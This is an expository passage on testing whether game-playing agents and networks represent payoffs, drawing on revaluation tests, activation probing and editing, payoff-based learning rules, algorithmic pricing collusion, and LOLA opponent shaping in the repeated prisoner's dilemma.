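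Two cooperating agents never receive P, so they won't encounter the change in ordinary play. With a language model, the experimenter only has to edit a number in the prompt. With an agent that learns from rewards, the experimenter can start it in mutual defection several times, let it collect 2 points each time, and then return it to the opening round to see what it does. Russek and colleagues describe a similar design for mazes, where the animal finds food at a location without walking there from the starting point.

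Some learners pass this test without calculating from the rules of the game. A successor representation stores how often the agent expects to visit each future situation, with later visits discounted, and keeps the rewards separately. To value a choice, the agent multiplies the expected visits to each situation by its reward and adds up the results. In this game, the agent would store "one round of T, then 1.5 rounds of P" for defecting. When it learns that P is 2, it calculates the value of defecting as 5 + 1.5 × 2 = 8 and defects immediately.

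The successor representation fails if what follows an action changes. Suppose the agent starts several times from the round after its own defection, and finds that the co-player no longer retaliates. Defecting from the start is now worth 2.5 × 5 = 12.5. A model-based learner would work this out, but the successor representation still predicts 1.5 rounds of mutual defection after an opening defection, so its value for defecting stays at 6.5. People may sometimes rely on something similar. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites experiments in which people had difficulty adjusting to this kind of change. To learn how an agent uses payoffs, an experimenter should therefore vary the co-player's strategy as well as the payoffs.

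### What each agent should do

The table gives predictions for three agents that all begin by cooperating with the grim-trigger player at δ = 0.6. The first has a fixed strategy, the second is a learner with cached values, and the third computes the two sums from the stated payoffs. Each row describes what happens before the agent has played a complete game under the new conditions, unless the entry mentions later learning.

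| Change | Fixed strategy | Cached values | Computes from stated payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| P rises from 1 to 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates; can learn to defect later | Defects |
| Every payoff x becomes 2x + 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| The two actions swap names | Chooses the old name, so it defects | Chooses the old name, so it defects; can relearn later | Chooses the new name and cooperates |
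| Only the co-player's payoffs change | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates, unless it predicts the co-player's moves from those payoffs |

The fixed strategy and the cached learner do the same thing in every row. Only further learning can separate them, and only if the cached learner tries defecting often enough to discover the new value of P. The third agent differs from them in the first and third rows, but only the first row tests whether it responds to the size of a payoff. Even there, one change in P is weak evidence, because an agent might defect whenever any number goes up. Raising P to 1.5 is a useful check, because defecting is then worth 7.25 and an agent that computes the sums should still cooperate.

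In the third row, the two actions swap names but keep their payoffs, so the name that used to mean "cooperate" now means "defect". An agent that has learned to prefer a word or a button, rather than its outcome, will choose wrongly. The last row tests whether the agent uses the co-player's payoff table. If the co-player's own P rises to 2, an agent that expects the co-player to compare the same two sums will expect it to defect, and should defect too. An agent that simply assumes the co-player plays grim trigger has no reason to change.

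Rescaling is a less clean test than the second row suggests, because it can change how often an agent cooperates. Doubling each payoff and adding 1 turns 5, 3, 1 and 0 into 11, 7, 3 and 1, which makes cooperating worth 17.5 and defecting 15.5. Cooperating still has the higher value, but the gap doubles from 1 to 2. An agent that always takes the higher value behaves the same, but one that chooses with probabilities proportional to exp(β × value) cooperates more often. With β = 1, its cooperation rate rises from 73% to 88%. The doubling causes the whole increase, since adding 1 to every payoff raises both values by 2.5 and doesn't affect the choice.

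A cached learner of this noisy kind will not react at first, because its stored values are still 7.5 and 6.5. It mostly cooperates and receives 7 each time, so its value for cooperating rises before its value for defecting does. For a while, it may cooperate more than 88% of the time, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it had misunderstood the new payoffs.

### Reading a network's activations

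Researchers can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent calculates or uses a lookup table that covers every game in the test, so they also examine activations. A linear probe estimates a payoff as w · h + b, where h is the list of activations. The researcher fits the weights w and the constant b on some games, then tests them on others. High accuracy may mean that the network contains the information in a simple form, or that the probe itself has learned the answers.

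*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this second possibility with probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. It compared each probe's accuracy on parts of speech with its accuracy on a control task, where every word had an arbitrary label that the probe could only memorise. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network, so the neural network's high score on parts of speech is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents them. An equivalent control for payoffs would give each payoff table an arbitrary number and measure how well the probe learned those numbers.

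However, a low control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probes used activations from a network with random weights, so the trained network's activations had also helped the probes predict the arbitrary labels.

Probes can also pick up something that is only correlated with the payoffs. Games with a high P will tend to contain more defection, for instance, and a probe could estimate P from the recent moves. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) faced a similar problem, because a probe could predict success from a state's position in the chain of reasoning. The researchers trained control probes on success labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes scored higher than the controls by an average of 0.284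 in one language model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A payoff experiment could shuffle the values of P among games with the same history of moves.

Another useful comparison is with a probe that reads the network's input directly. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used this when looking for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. If the input contains the four payoffs, reading P from the activations shows little. The same is true of the value of defecting when δ is fixed at 0.6, because that value is T + 1.5P, which a linear probe could get from the input. The threshold (T−R)/(T−P) is a better target because it isn't linear in the payoffs. If a linear probe reads it more accurately from the trained network than from the input or an untrained network, the trained network has probably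 done some of the calculation.

None of this works on a network trained and tested with a single payoff table. P is 1 in every example, so a probe with all its weights at zero and b = 1 is always right without using the activations. Changing P for the test doesn't help if the network receives only past moves, because its activations stay the same. Probing for expected future reward, which does vary with the last round's outcome, doesn't help either if the agent remembers only that outcome. There are then just four cases, and if the activations distinguish them well enough, a linear probe can map them to any four numbers, not just the expected rewards. The researcher therefore has to vary the payoffs across games and let the network observe them, either as numbers in its input or through the rewards it receives.

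### Changing a network's activations

To check whether a network uses the information a probe has found, researchers often delete the direction in the activations that the probe relies on and measure how much worse the network does. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this deletion often removes very little of that information. In small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, a new probe trained after the deletion matched the original probe's accuracy in every case checked. In one network, the original probe's accuracy was 0.987 and the new probe's was 0.988.

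Jiang explains this with a network that stores a fact y twice, as (y, y). If the probe reads the first copy, deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second. The network will fail if it relied on the first copy but not if it relied on the second, and y is still stored either way. A network that stored P twice could therefore keep responding to payoffs after a researcher had apparently removed P.

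A better test removes one direction after another until no linear probe does better than chance, then compares the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, this reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, against less than 3% for random directions. Information that linear probes can't detect could still remain.

Researchers can also edit the information rather than remove it. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) used probes to find the agent's planned moves, changed its activations so that the probes gave a different plan, and counted how often the agent followed the new plan. For payoffs, adding w/|w|² to the activations raises the probe's estimate of P by exactly 1. In the game against grim trigger, an agent that uses P should then switch from cooperating to defecting, even though its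 input still gives P as 1.

A network could switch actions after an edit even if the edited direction doesn't represent the payoffs. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues showing that an edit can act through a normally dormant pathway and change the output as if the feature had changed. The edited direction might also push the network towards defecting. Swapping the names of the actions would rule out a push towards a particular word, but not towards defection in general.

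Varying δ can distinguish a change in P from a general push towards defection. At δ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 1 point more than defecting, and each extra point of P adds 1.5 to the value of defecting, so P has to rise by about 0.67 before the agent should switch. At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 6 points more (15 versus 9), and each extra point of P adds 4, so P has to rise by 1.5. The edit needed to make the agent switch should therefore be 2.25 times as large at δ = 0.8 as at δ = 0.6 if the direction represents P, and six times as large if it adds directly to the value of defecting.

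## Can agents learn to cooperate from their own rewards alone?

These tests apply to an agent that has finished learning, so they don't show how much it had to know about the payoffs while it learned. Some learning rules require the whole payoff structure. Others use only the rewards the agent has received, and agents that follow such rules sometimes learn to cooperate. These agents are never given a payoff table, although they may store some information about payoffs as they learn.

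### What a learning rule may use

Game theorists sort learning rules by the information they need. An uncoupled rule uses the player's own payoff function (its own payoff table) and everyone's past moves, but nobody else's payoffs. Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, write such a rule as

pᵢ(t) = Fᵢ(a(0), …, a(t−1); Uᵢ),

where pᵢ(t) gives player i's probabilities for its actions in round t, a(0) to a(t−1) are the moves that all the players made in earlier rounds, and Uᵢ is player i's payoff function. A payoff-based rule, also called completely uncoupled, has less to go on:

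pᵢ(t) = Fᵢ(aᵢ(0), uᵢ(0), …, aᵢ(t−1), uᵢ(t−1)).

Here aᵢ is the player's own action in a round and uᵢ is the payoff it received. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (Talebi, 2013) compares this player's situation to facing a black box. The player doesn't know its own payoff function or even how many other players there are.

| Kind of rule | Payoffs it uses | Sees others' moves? | Example |
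|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | Everyone's payoff functions | Yes | Predicting the co-player's move from its payoffs |
| Uncoupled | Its own payoff function | Yes | Comparing the two sums against grim trigger |
| Payoff-based | Only the payoffs it has received | No | Repeating a move that paid more than 2 points |

The Q-learner described earlier falls between the last two rows. It sees the co-player's last move, but it learns about its own payoffs one reward at a time.

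In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its strategy alone. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) studies players who adjust their strategies smoothly and without randomness, each reacting to everyone's current strategies. It proves that no uncoupled rule of this kind reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one.

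One of their proofs uses a game with three players, each of whom wants to choose differently from the next. In equilibrium, all three choose each action half the time. A slight change to player 3's payoffs moves the equilibrium so that player 1 uses one action 51% of the time, while the others stay at 50%. A successful rule must leave player 1 at 51% in the changed game. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave it at 51% in the original game when the others are at 50%, even though it should move back to 50%. The same is true of the other two players. Since none of them corrects its own drift, the original game's equilibrium is unstable.

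Later work found ways around this limit. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) allowed random moves and a memory of two rounds. A player repeats its action if nobody changed their action between the last two rounds and its own was a best reply. Otherwise it picks at random. This rule reaches an equilibrium in every game that has one without randomised choices. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2023) gave smoothly adjusting players extra internal states that track how payoffs have been changing. With suitable states, the players can approach a given equilibrium in which everyone randomises, if they start close enough. But for any fixed choice of states within the family of rules studied, there is a game in which the players fail to approach an equilibrium.

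These results don't rule out learning to cooperate, because they concern rules for reaching an equilibrium, and the only equilibrium of a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Under the two-round rule, players would choose at random until they both happened to defect twice in a row, and then defect forever. Rules based on regret also lead players towards defection. Regret is the difference between what a player received and what another action would have earned against the same moves by the others. After ten rounds of mutual cooperation with the standard payoffs, a player's regret at not defecting is 10 × (5 − 3) = 20, which makes it more likely to defect. A learning rule that leads to cooperation must therefore do something other than choose a best reply to the co-player's current move.

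### Win-stay lose-shift

Win-stay lose-shift can produce cooperation with very little information. Its payoff-based form is the threshold player described earlier, which repeats a move if the payoff was high enough and otherwise switches. This can be seen as the simplest possible learning rule, since it makes rewarded actions more likely and unrewarded ones less likely.

Suppose two such players are cooperating and the first defects by mistake. The moves are now (D, C), with payoffs of 5 and 0. The first player has won and keeps defecting, while the second has lost and switches to defection. At (D, D) both receive 1, which counts as a loss, so both switch back to cooperation. The players can recover from the mistake in this way without seeing each other's moves or knowing that the other exists.

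The recovery depends on where the threshold lies.

| Threshold | What follows a single mistake |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Nobody ever switches, so play stays at (D, C) |
| Between 0 and 1 | Play reaches (D, D) and stays there |
| Between 1 and 3 | Play returns to (C, C) |
| Between 3 and 5 | Play alternates between (D, D) and (C, C) |
| Above 5 | Play alternates between (D, C) and (C, D) |

Only a threshold between P and R restores lasting cooperation. Such a threshold captures only one fact about the payoff structure, that mutual cooperation yields more than the threshold and mutual defection yields less. With a threshold of 1.5, the player would behave the same if T were 2 instead of 5, even though defecting against a cooperator would then bring no gain.

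The player also doesn't respond to incentives as a calculating agent would. Against win-stay lose-shift, permanent defection earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, because the co-player returns to cooperation every second round. At δ = 0.9, this is worth about 31.05, while steady cooperation is worth 30. With the standard payoffs, defection is better for every δ below 1. Two win-stay lose-shift players keep cooperating with each other, although an agent that calculated these values would defect against either of them.

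### Cooperation between people who don't know they have a partner

Psychologists found something similar in people in the 1950s. Sidowski paired volunteers and put them in separate rooms. Each volunteer had two buttons, a score display and electrodes on one hand. One button gave points to the person in the other room, and the second gave that person an electric shock. The volunteers tried to gain points and avoid shocks, but most did not know that anyone else was involved. This set-up became known as the minimal social situation.

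Colman, Pulford and colleagues (2010), in *Learning to cooperate without awareness in multiplayer minimal social situations*, show how to derive this game from the prisoner's dilemma. Starting from payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they replace the two highest with a win and the two lowest with a loss. This puts the cut between P and R, exactly where win-stay lose-shift needs it. The rule therefore reaches mutual cooperation by the third round at the latest, whatever the first moves:

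- (C, C) stays at (C, C).
- (D, D) goes to (C, C).
- (C, D) and (D, C) go to (D, D) and then to (C, C).

People learn much more slowly. Colman and colleagues report that in typical early experiments without shocks, the share of cooperative choices reached about 75% after 200 rounds, and only a few pairs settled on cooperating every time. Telling people that they controlled each other's outcomes made no difference in Sidowski's experiment and little difference in a later one.

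Larger groups test more strictly whether people use win-stay lose-shift. Suppose the players sit in a circle and each one's choice rewards or punishes the next. In a group of four, a single defection eventually leads everyone to defect, and then everyone switches to cooperation together. In a group of three, a single defection ends full cooperation for good. From (D, C, C), play goes to (D, D, C), (D, C, D), (C, D, D) and back to (D, D, C), so two of the three defect in every round after the first. Coleman, Colman and Thomas proved in 1990 that the rule always leads to full cooperation if the group size is a power of two. In odd-sized groups, it does so only if everyone starts with the same move. In groups of six, only 4 of the 64 starting positions lead to full cooperation.

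Colman and colleagues tested these predictions with 85 people who chose between two keys 200 times and received either 5 pence or nothing each time. The computer added random delays so that the timing would not reveal that other people were involved, and no participant guessed. In pairs, cooperation rose from 57% in the first 50 rounds to 67% in the last 50. A standard comparison of the four blocks of rounds narrowly missed statistical significance, but a more sensitive analysis of the whole series confirmed the rise. Groups of three, four and six showed no learning. Groups of four should have learned to cooperate, so people were not following the exact rule.

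The players most likely followed a noisy version of the rule of repeating a rewarded choice and switching after an unrewarded one. They repeated a rewarded choice about twice as often as they abandoned it, but after an unrewarded choice they stayed or switched about equally often. Colman and colleagues simulated players who began by breaking the rule 20% of the time after a win and 50% after a loss, with both rates halving every 200 rounds. Cooperation rose from 54% to 67% in simulated pairs but stayed near 50% in simulated groups of four, because a new mistake usually came before the group had recovered from the last one. The model is less accurate about losses, because real players' error rate after a loss stayed between 45% and 56% throughout, while the simulated rate fell considerably. Real players would be better described as repeating rewarded choices and guessing after unrewarded ones.

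In another experiment, participants could talk after every ten rounds, and the experimenter told them after round 30 that their choices affected each other. Two of the five groups of three were cooperating perfectly by the last ten rounds, which win-stay lose-shift can't explain. Colman and colleagues attribute this to sudden insight, so different groups can arrive at the same choices through slow reinforcement or through understanding.

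All of these experiments have a serious limitation as evidence about social dilemmas. Reducing the payoffs to wins and losses removes the difference between T and R, and therefore the temptation to defect. A player's choice has no effect on its own payoff in that round, so players give up nothing by cooperating.

### When rewards teach people to stop contributing

In public-goods games, individual players still gain by contributing less. In one version, each player can contribute up to 20 coins, and each coin contributed returns 0.4 coins to everyone in a group of three. The group receives 1.2 coins in total, but the contributor loses 0.6 overall. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, Burton-Chellew and West (2022) presented this game to people as a choice of how many coins to put into a virtual black box with uncertain returns. Some people unknowingly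 played with each other, and others played with computers that contributed random amounts.

People learned from their payoffs to contribute less. By round 16, the average contribution was 3.0 coins with human groupmates and 4.7 with computers, not a statistically significant difference. The computers never learned or responded, so individual trial and error was enough to cause the decline. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, contributions to the black box fell from 40–50% to about 15%, much as they did when people knew the rules and could see what others contributed. Falling contributions in ordinary public-goods games may therefore partly reflect people learning what earns them more, rather than withdrawing their help from selfish partners.

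Learning was harder when the return per coin was 0.8 or the group had twelve members. In both cases, people still contributed around 10 coins after 16 rounds, and the averages took 40 rounds to fall to 6.2 and 5.4. A rough calculation suggests the reason is that the cost of contributing was smaller relative to the random variation in payoffs. In the original game, contributing 20 coins rather than none costs 12, and the two computers' random contributions give the payoff a standard deviation of about 3.4. With a return of 0.8, the cost is only 4 and the standard deviation is about 6.9. In the group of twelve, the cost is again 12, but the standard deviation is about 8. People who kept contributing in these games were not necessarily more generous, since they had a weaker signal to learn from.

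Simple reinforcement thus leads agents towards cooperation when cooperating doesn't lower their own payoff, and away from it when contributing does. A payoff-based rule needs something more than simple reinforcement to produce cooperation reliably in a true dilemma.

### A rule that finds the best total

Marden and colleagues' algorithm has such an ingredient. They designed it for engineering problems such as wind farms, where each turbine affects the wind reaching the others in ways that nobody can model precisely. Each agent stores a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and a mood, which is either content or discontent. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and a small number ε controls how often the agents experiment. Each round works as follows.

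1. A content agent plays its benchmark action, except that with probability εᶜ it tries another, where the exponent c is larger than the number of agents. A discontent agent picks any action at random.
2. The agent receives a payoff u. If it was content and both its action and its payoff match the benchmarks, nothing changes.
3. In every other case, the new action and payoff become the benchmarks. The agent becomes content with probability ε^(1−u) and discontent otherwise.

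High payoffs are therefore more likely to make an agent content, but even a payoff of 0 does so occasionally. Marden and colleagues apply this to a prisoner's dilemma with T = 2/3, R = 1/2, P = 1/3 and S = 0. With ε = 0.01, two discontent players accept each outcome with these probabilities:

| Outcome | Payoffs | Chance that each becomes content | Chance that both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1/2, 1/2 | 10%, 10% | 1% |
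| One defects | 2/3, 0 | 21.5%, 1% | 0.22% |
| Both defect | 1/3, 1/3 | 4.6%, 4.6% | 0.22% |

Multiplying the two players' chances of accepting an outcome adds the exponents, so the chance that both accept depends only on the sum of their payoffs. The agents can therefore maximise this total even though neither can observe it. They are about 4.6 times as likely to accept mutual cooperation as any other single outcome, and the ratio rises to 10 at ε = 0.001. Once both are content, they repeat their actions until one experiments, which is equally rare at every outcome. An experiment changes both players' payoffs and usually makes at least one of them discontent, which restarts the search.

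The theorem is that as ε approaches 0, the only states that keep a positive share of the time are those in which everyone is content and the total payoff is as high as possible. The outcome need not be an equilibrium. But the game must be interdependent, meaning that no group of players can be unaffected by what everyone else does. Marden and colleagues give an example of a game that fails this condition, in which the row player gets 1/2 from one action and 1/4 from the other, whatever the column player does. The row player settles on the first action, and the column player's poor results never make it switch, although the total would be higher if both chose the second action.

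The guarantee also holds only in the limit, and small values of ε make the search very slow. It does not cover fairness either. If T + S exceeded 2R, the algorithm would favour one player defecting while the other cooperated, because that outcome would have the highest total payoff.

A selfish agent would not follow this algorithm if its co-player did. It could defect and wait for the co-player to become content with cooperating for a payoff of 0. Each time the discontent co-player cooperates, it has a 1% chance of becoming content at ε = 0.01, but it then stays content for more than 10,000 rounds on average. If the co-player instead settles on defection, the selfish agent can cooperate for one round, which changes the co-player's payoff and usually makes it discontent again. By repeating this, the selfish agent would receive 2/3 instead of 1/2 in most rounds. The algorithm suits turbines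 because a designer can install it in all of them and cares only about total power.

After the agents have settled on cooperation, each stores the number 1/2, which is R, as its benchmark. The benchmark affects the agent's behaviour, since a payoff that doesn't match it can make the agent discontent, and it can be out of date. It can therefore reasonably be said to represent a payoff, but only the one the agent last received. If T changed, the agents wouldn't respond until one of them experimented. If R rose to 0.55, each agent would have about an 87% chance of becoming discontent and leaving its cooperative action, even though cooperation had just become more rewarding.

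### Judging a partner by results

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, designed an agent that protects itself better. It has a cooperative policy and a selfish one, and it chooses between them by comparing its average reward so far with a threshold. Above the threshold it cooperates, and otherwise it plays selfishly. The threshold is

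(1−α) × (average reward when both cooperate) + α × (average reward when cooperating with a defector),

where α sets how lenient the agent is. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, these averages are R = 3 and S = 0, so α = 0.1 gives a threshold of 2.7.

The agent doesn't need to see its partner. In Fishery, one of the test games, two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point, but those that swim across to the other side mature and are worth 3. Cooperating means leaving the young fish for the other agent. The agent soon stopped cooperating with partners that took everything and kept cooperating with those that didn't.

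The finished agent chooses between its two policies using only its own past rewards, but its learning was not payoff-based. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained the selfish policy on each agent's own reward but the cooperative policy on the sum of both agents' rewards, and they set the threshold by simulating games between the policies.

Two proven long-run guarantees apply to games in which average rewards settle down regardless of the starting point. If the co-player always cooperates, both players eventually earn the full cooperative average. If the co-player's behaviour keeps the agent's average below the threshold, the co-player earns no more than it would from mutual defection. Neither guarantee limits how long this takes. With a threshold of 2.7, a co-player that starts defecting after 10 rounds of mutual cooperation can exploit the agent twice before the agent responds. After 100 rounds,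 it can do so twelve times, because the long record of good results keeps the agent's average up.

Luck makes the delay worse. In a version of the video game Pong, scoring gives one player 1 point and takes 2 from the other, so the players cooperate by rallying gently without scoring. A partner earned 3.3 points more by cooperating with the agent than by defecting. Peysakhovich and Lerer then changed the penalty to 20 points with a 10% chance, which has the same average. In games of 1,000 time steps, a partner now earned 5.7 points more by defecting. With another agent, which judged each of its partner's actions by the expected gain, the partner still earned 2.5 points more by cooperating. But that agent needed to see the actions and estimate their consequences for the partner.

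In the matrix game, the threshold depends on R and S but not on T or P. The agent stores this threshold, which can explain a mistake. If R fell from 3 to 2.5 for both players, the agent's average reward would eventually drop below the threshold of 2.7, and the agent would start defecting against a partner that was still cooperating.

### Do pricing algorithms learn to punish?

Competing sellers face a dilemma too. Each gains by undercutting the other, but both earn more if they cooperate by keeping prices high, at their customers' expense. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning agents set prices in a simulated market. Each agent saw the previous period's prices and received its own profit as its reward. The agents couldn't communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price.

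An agent might charge a high price whatever its rival does, so high prices alone don't show that the agents had learned to sustain cooperation. The researchers therefore forced one agent to cut its price for a single period after learning had ended. The other agent cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices, which looks like punishment followed by forgiveness.

Critics suspect that many such results reflect failed learning. In *Collusion by Mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) argue that agents can end up with high prices because they have explored too little, and show that more thorough exploration makes them compete harder. To see how this can happen in the prisoner's dilemma, suppose that a Q-learner with no memory and γ = 0.9 has an entry of 30 for cooperating and an entry of 10 for defecting, left over from a period of mutual defection. Its co-player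 now cooperates whatever the agent does. Trying defection once returns 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32. If each trial moves the entry for defecting a tenth of the way towards 32, the entry is only 12.2 after the first trial and doesn't pass 30 until the 23rd. An agent that stops exploring before then will keep cooperating, although its co-player would not have punished it for defecting.

A forced deviation would reveal that this agent's co-player doesn't retaliate. But retaliation isn't conclusive either, because the deviation puts the rival in a situation it has rarely met. Its entries for that situation may be left over from early learning, so its price cut might be arbitrary. A stronger test is to hold the rival's policy fixed and calculate whether any other policy would earn more against it. If undercutting would earn more, the punishment isn't sustaining the high prices.

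Calvano and colleagues accepted part of the criticism in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (2023). They found that such agents sometimes reach high prices even in markets designed to make collusion impossible, and that the rate and manner of exploration help determine which kind of result appears. Q-learners can still learn real punishment. Those that Geng and colleagues analysed in 2026 can settle on grim trigger at some levels of exploration. Researchers therefore have to check whether high prices come from punishment in each learning set-up.

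Even real punishment wouldn't show that the trained agents use the payoffs when they choose. The forced deviation changes a price, which each agent's policy takes as input. A revaluation test would change the profits instead, and with learning switched off, these agents would fail it, as would any policy that doesn't take payoffs as input.

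## What must agents know about each other to learn cooperation?

Q-learners can sometimes learn to punish a rival that undercuts them, but reinforcement learners that treat each other as part of the environment usually learn to defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Researchers have tried to prevent this by having agents account for how their co-players learn. The methods differ in how much each agent must know about the other, and only some use the co-player's payoffs.

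### Why independent learners defect

Independent learning doesn't always lead to conflict. In the apple-gathering game described earlier, Leibo and colleagues trained two Q-learners that used neural networks instead of tables. The agents became aggressive when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the other player for longer, but stayed fairly peaceful when apples were plentiful. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt the same prey, and both get a reward if they are close to it when one of them catches it. The agents hunted together more as this group reward grew.

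Results in the repeated prisoner's dilemma were much worse. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of independent learners whose strategies remembered one round and were defined by five probabilities. The payoffs were T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3, and the discount factor γ was 0.96, far above the grim-trigger threshold of 0.5. Over 50 runs, the agents averaged −1.98 a round, close to the −2 they would have received if both had always defected.

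A simplified version of this game shows why. Add 2 to every payoff, so that T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. Cooperating now costs a player 1 and gives the co-player 2. Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability q in every round, while agent 1 cooperates with probability p after a defection and p + s after cooperation, so that s measures how strongly it reciprocates. In a long game with little discounting, agent 1 cooperates in a share p + sq of the rounds, and the average payoffs are

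V₁ = 2q − (p + sq) and V₂ = 2(p + sq) − q.

An independent learner changes its policy to raise its own payoff, assuming the other player's policy stays fixed. For agent 1, raising p changes V₁ at a rate of −1, and raising s changes it at a rate of −q. Both rates are negative, so agent 1 learns to cooperate less and to reciprocate less. Agent 2's payoff changes with q at a rate of 2s − 1, so agent 2 learns to defect whenever s is below one half. Reciprocating would raise agent 1's payoff later by teaching agent 2 to cooperate, but agent 1's learning rule does not account for this effect.

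### Learning to change the co-player

The method that Foerster and colleagues proposed, called LOLA, includes the missing effect. It is a form of opponent shaping, which is learning that takes into account how one's own behaviour changes what the co-player learns. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that specify the two policies, and let ∇₁ and ∇₂ stand for rates of change with respect to each. An independent learner takes the step

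θ₁ ← θ₁ + α∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂),

where α is its step size. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise the return it will get after the co-player has taken one learning step of its own, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). It assumes that the co-player is an independent learner with step size η, so

Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

For a small step, the new return is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

The agent then differentiates this with respect to θ₁. In the second term, it counts only the influence of θ₁ on Δθ₂ and treats ∇₂V₁ as fixed. The resulting update is

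θ₁ ← θ₁ + α∇₁V₁ + αη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The last term multiplies how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's policy changes by how much agent 1's policy alters the direction in which agent 2 learns.

In the simplified game, agent 1 gains 2 − s for each unit increase in q, and each unit of s raises agent 2's incentive to cooperate by 2. The extra term for s is therefore 2η(2 − s), and the total becomes −q + 2η(2 − s). At q = 0.5, s = 0 and η = 0.6, this is −0.5 + 2.4 = 1.9, so agent 1 learns to reciprocate more. The extra term for p is zero, because cooperating after defections gives agent 2 no reason to cooperate, so the total for p stays at −1. If η is above 0.5, the total for s is positive at every value of s and q, and agent 1 ends up with p = 0 and s = 1, which is tit-for-tat apart from the first move.

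Pairs of LOLA agents in the full game averaged a reward of −1.06 a round, close to the −1 of complete cooperation. Foerster and colleagues report 81% tit-for-tat play for LOLA agents, compared with 20.8% for independent learners. The 20.8% can't mean that a fifth of the independent learners cooperated throughout, because their average reward would then have been about −1.8.

### The learner and the policy

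The extra term contains V₂, the co-player's expected return, so a LOLA agent needs the co-player's payoffs, or a substitute for them, to calculate the term. In the exact version, the experimenter supplies both players' return functions. Another version estimates the term from games, using the rewards the co-player received. Foerster and colleagues also tested agents that had to infer the co-player's policy from its moves. The inferred policy replaces only θ₂, so these agents still used the co-player's rewards.

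Those tests used the Coin Game, in which a player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is their colour. Agents with direct access to the co-player's policy took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60% when they had to infer the policy. Independent learners picked up coins regardless of colour.

The policy LOLA produces in the matrix game contains none of this information about payoffs. Suppose agent 2 gains b, rather than 2, from agent 1's cooperation. The extra term for s becomes bη(2 − s). If b is 0, the term disappears and agent 1 learns like an independent learner. If b is 3, agent 1 moves towards tit-for-tat faster than when b is 2 but reaches the same tit-for-tat, so nobody could tell from the finished policy which of the two values b had.

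The revaluation test therefore gives different results for the learner and the policy. Changing b from 2 to 0 between two exact LOLA updates changes the next update, before the agents have played another round. A wrong value of b would also explain a wrong update. The learner thus meets all three requirements for a representation, because it contains the information, uses it and makes errors when it is wrong. The same change after training has no effect on the tit-for-tat policy.

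So a process that computes with both players' payoffs can produce an agent that represents neither player's payoffs. It is less clear whether the learner represents payoffs in the sampled version of LOLA, because it uses the co-player's recorded rewards but doesn't store them as a table or have values for outcomes that haven't occurred.

### When identical policies learn differently

A functional account of the finished policy also leaves out the network's weights, which affect how the agent behaves after its next update. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) set up two neural networks with different weights but the same probability of cooperating in every situation. After a single LOLA update, the two policies were very different.

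This happens because LOLA takes steps in a policy's parameters rather than in its behaviour. Suppose agent 2 stores its cooperation probability q either directly or as a number φ with q = 2φ. Policies with q = 0.5 and φ = 0.25 behave identically. But a change in φ has twice the effect on agent 2's return as the same change in q, so the learning step in φ is twice as large. Each unit of φ also moves q by two, so the expected change in q is four times as large.

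In the simplified game, this can reverse what agent 1 learns. Suppose q = 0.5, s = 0 and η = 0.1. If agent 2 stores q directly, the total for s is −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1, and agent 1 learns to reciprocate less. If agent 2 stores φ, the extra term rises from 0.4 to 1.6 and the total is 1.1, so agent 1 learns to reciprocate more. Agent 2 would behave the same in both cases, so an agent that sees only its co-player's moves cannot tell which total is correct.

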